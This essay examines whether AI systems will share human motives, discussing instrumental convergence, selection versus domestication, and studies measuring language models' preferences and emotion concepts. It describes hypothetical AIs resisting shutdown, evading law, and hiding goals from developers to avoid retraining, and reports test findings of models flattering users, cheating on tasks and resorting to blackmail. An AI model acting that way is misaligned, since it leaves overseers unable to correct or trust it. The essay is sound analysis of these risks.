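Finding things out is one of several subgoals that help with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share such subgoals, including staying in operation and gaining resources. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes an early version from Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise.

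A simple model shows why. Suppose an AI can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off has a one in ten chance of coming first. Otherwise, the AI does better by staying on. Money works similarly, because it gives its owner more outcomes to choose from.

Developers don't choose goals at random, though. They may train a system to accept being switched off, or give it a small task that it can finish with the resources it already has. Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency that training may strengthen or weaken, and Omohundro's own wording allows for exceptions.

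Even where the tendency is strong, it doesn't make minds human-like. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Both this AI and one that wanted to cure malaria would want money, computers and time. For a while the two might behave much like each other and like an ambitious person. But many people come to enjoy wealth or status for its own sake, while the titanium AI would value money only as a means of making cubes and would spend all of it on them.

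Human drives may have evolved partly because they serve these same subgoals. Jacob Cannell explains much of human motivation by *empowerment*, which roughly means having many options in the future. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes agrees that many innate drives tend to increase empowerment, but says that people mostly don't act on them for that reason. A quick-tempered person may benefit because others learn not to cross him, even if he has never thought about it. An AI that could work out the value of a fierce reputation wouldn't need a temper. Such drives only approximate the pursuit of empowerment, and they can stop being useful when circumstances change, as a quick temper might for someone who works at a large company.

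### A simple process with different rewards

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that AI training could form values in much the way that people do. His argument is roughly this:

1. The learning procedures that work best in AI are simple ones, run on a large scale.
2. Simplicity should have helped evolution for the same reason, so the brain probably learns by a simple procedure too, and forms its values by one.
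3. So AI training could share that procedure without the special features of human ancestry.

Pope points out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was terrible at multiplication, as people are without pencil and paper. Nothing in its design came from our ancestors' lives on the savanna, so he takes the shared weakness as a sign that general learners are alike. The weakness is some evidence about reasoning, but multiplication may simply be hard for any system that has to answer in a few steps. It is very little evidence about values.

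On Pope's account, the brain's reward circuits respond to fairly crude signals, and the learning part of the brain comes to value other things that accompany reward. For example, a child whose parents feed and comfort her may come to love her parents, not just the food and comfort. Pope suggests that a person's many values then bargain with one another. This could explain why many people would refuse a device that gave them constant pleasure, since their other values would go unmet. He also thinks that greater power makes it possible to satisfy weaker values more fully. Humans have driven many species extinct, but he expects that few people would choose to continue if they had unlimited power. He admits that protecting the weaker values inside a very capable AI would be hard.

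Even if Pope is right about all this, AI could end up with values quite different from human values. Byrnes's reply to Cannell, that different reward functions lead to different desires, also applies to Pope's argument. A child gets reward from food and companionship, while a business might reward an AI for closing sales, so different things would correlate with reward for each of them.

The reply matters more if human reward functions are complicated, and Byrnes and Cannell disagree about that. They argued, for example, about why young children from several countries reportedly prefer photographs of savanna with trees. Byrnes thinks the brainstem may contain a crude calculation that makes certain scenes pleasant, because an animal that had to learn by trial and error which places were dangerous might die before it learned. He doesn't think the calculation detects trees as such, and compares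 it to the so-called innate face detector, which he says really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Cannell thinks an innate drive for information explains nearly all of our taste in scenery. They also disagreed about whether a river outside the window still provides useful information after three years.

They also differ over social status. Byrnes strongly believes people have an innate drive for it. Cannell thinks infants learn to seek status the way they learn to move their limbs, because their parents' beliefs have a huge effect on what happens to them. Yet Cannell found it reasonable that describing the whole human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. He thinks most of the innate complexity supports sexual attraction and altruism.

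If Cannell is right, a general learner might well become curious and status-seeking without being designed to, but developers would still have to build in the instincts that support altruism. Cannell's simpler theory of human motives is therefore not much more reassuring than Byrnes's, since altruism is the motive people would most like an AI to have.

### Natural selection or domestication

Competition between AI systems could also affect their motives. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will act on AIs and tend to make them selfish. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects an AI that avoids getting caught breaking the law to outcompete one that never breaks it, because the first has more options.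 An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. By "selfish" he means that a system spreads at others' expense, whatever it intends. In this sense even a liver fluke is selfish, since it makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat them both.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind, whereas people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers also make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from rival systems, which makes the process even less like natural selection.

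Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, because *domesticated* here means only that people control their reproduction. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time.

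An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks. But instrumental convergence, which they set aside as outside their subject, could give an unselfish AI a reason to deceive. For example, an AI that cared only about curing malaria might hide that goal from developers who would otherwise retrain it.

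Domestication seems the better description of AI development as long as people control which systems get copied. But neither view predicts human-like motives. If AIs became selfish, as Hendrycks expects, they would share that trait with flukes and lions as well as with us, and a domesticated AI would have whatever motives suited the people who selected it.

### Measuring what language models prefer

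Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure language models' values directly. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. To allow for the order of the options, they asked each question both ways round. They then looked for a *utility function*, a set of numbers that gives preferred outcomes higher values. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

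P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent in the largest. More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers pretrain them on overlapping data. If so, models trained on something else might have quite different preferences.

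Some of the preferences look human. As models got larger, their choices between money now and money later increasingly followed a *hyperbolic* curve, as people's tend to, in which the value of a delayed reward drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Other preferences don't look human. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If anything, one might expect models trained largely on English text to favour Americans, so copying doesn't mean a model will adopt the views most common among the writers.

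Such choices may not reveal much. A model that always picked the first option would look indifferent once researchers averaged over both orders. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that measures of models' cultural values changed a great deal with the format and wording of the questions. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that when 18 dilemmas were translated into English, each of eight models switched sides on between two and six of them. The differences between the models changed less than their answers did.

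Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences were consistent with one another. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and made each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about religious freedom might run from worshipping in secret to worshipping anywhere. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers a modest improvement over some other outcome should also prefer a bigger improvement over that outcome. A model passed the comparison between a ladder and an unrelated statement only if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's version as the versions became more desirable.

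Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. Yet when the researchers asked models to compare versions on the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. They could evidently recognise an improvement without consistently giving it more weight against other things. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent either, though letting a model reason before it answered helped every size of GPT-5.4:

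| Model, from smallest to largest | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A ladder has six steps, so if each step independently had a 92 per cent chance of going the right way, only about 61 per cent of ladders would pass. The test is also lenient in one way, since a model that always gave the same answer would pass. The results weaken the claim that larger models are developing a single, coherent set of values. They don't show that the models have no preferences, since Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models' choices generally followed the ladders.

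Coherence varied by subject. Models without reasoning had an average pass rate of 68 per cent on life and species but 38 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, the incoherence is itself a human feature, though more of humanity as a whole than of any one person.

All of these tests also rely on what a model chooses when asked, whereas a motive, as defined here, is something a system steers toward. Mazeika and colleagues come a little closer to testing for motives with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but they were still only answering questions.

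### Emotion concepts that affect preferences

Evidence from inside a model suggests that concepts and preferences are connected. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had it write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile".

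The patterns responded to the meaning of a text and not just its words. For instance, their strength changed when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller instead of a safe one, even though only the number differed.

The researchers then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that produced more of the "blissful" pattern tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71.

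To test whether the patterns affected the choices, the researchers took half of the activities and added the patterns to the network's activations while it read about them. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15 per cent of the time after a loss of 303.

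So a language model's concept of an emotion can influence its stated preferences as well as help it describe people. This influence counts against a complete separation between c and w. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the network learned these concepts to predict human writers. If so, the model copied them from human text, and they give no reason to expect similar motives in an AI that was never trained on such text.

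The resemblance to human emotion is also limited. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to the Assistant's mood, though the network can retrieve emotions it represented earlier in the text. They stress that their findings don't imply Claude feels anything. More human-like emotions wouldn't necessarily make a model safer either, since the patterns that represented emotions affected how often Claude flattered users, cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail in tests.

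### Whether a concept of goodness would survive optimisation

If concepts can influence preferences, a model that had learned what goodness is might also come to pursue it. According to Jan Kulveit, some people think this happened with Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that in training it learned a general concept of good that many other minds would share. If they are right, it would be safer to let AI systems make important decisions, and retraining such a model to serve narrower interests might make it worse.

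Kulveit doubts that we can assume motives converge as concepts do. One of his readers argued that human morality is an adaptation to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this view, different human cultures would share an idea of goodness, but intelligent insects living in colonies of close relatives might not share it. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well pick up something close to our idea, but Kulveit is concerned that it might not be the same.

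A small difference could matter a great deal in a system that searches hard for the best option. Suppose a model judges 99.9 per cent of possible plans as we would, but wrongly rates the rest as better than any plan that is actually good. Someone who checked a hundred plans at random would probably find no mistakes. But a million plans would include about a thousand that the model overrated, and if it chose the plan with the highest rating, it would choose one of those. Kulveit says he doesn't know whether models have learned a concept of goodness that would remain reliable under this kind of search.
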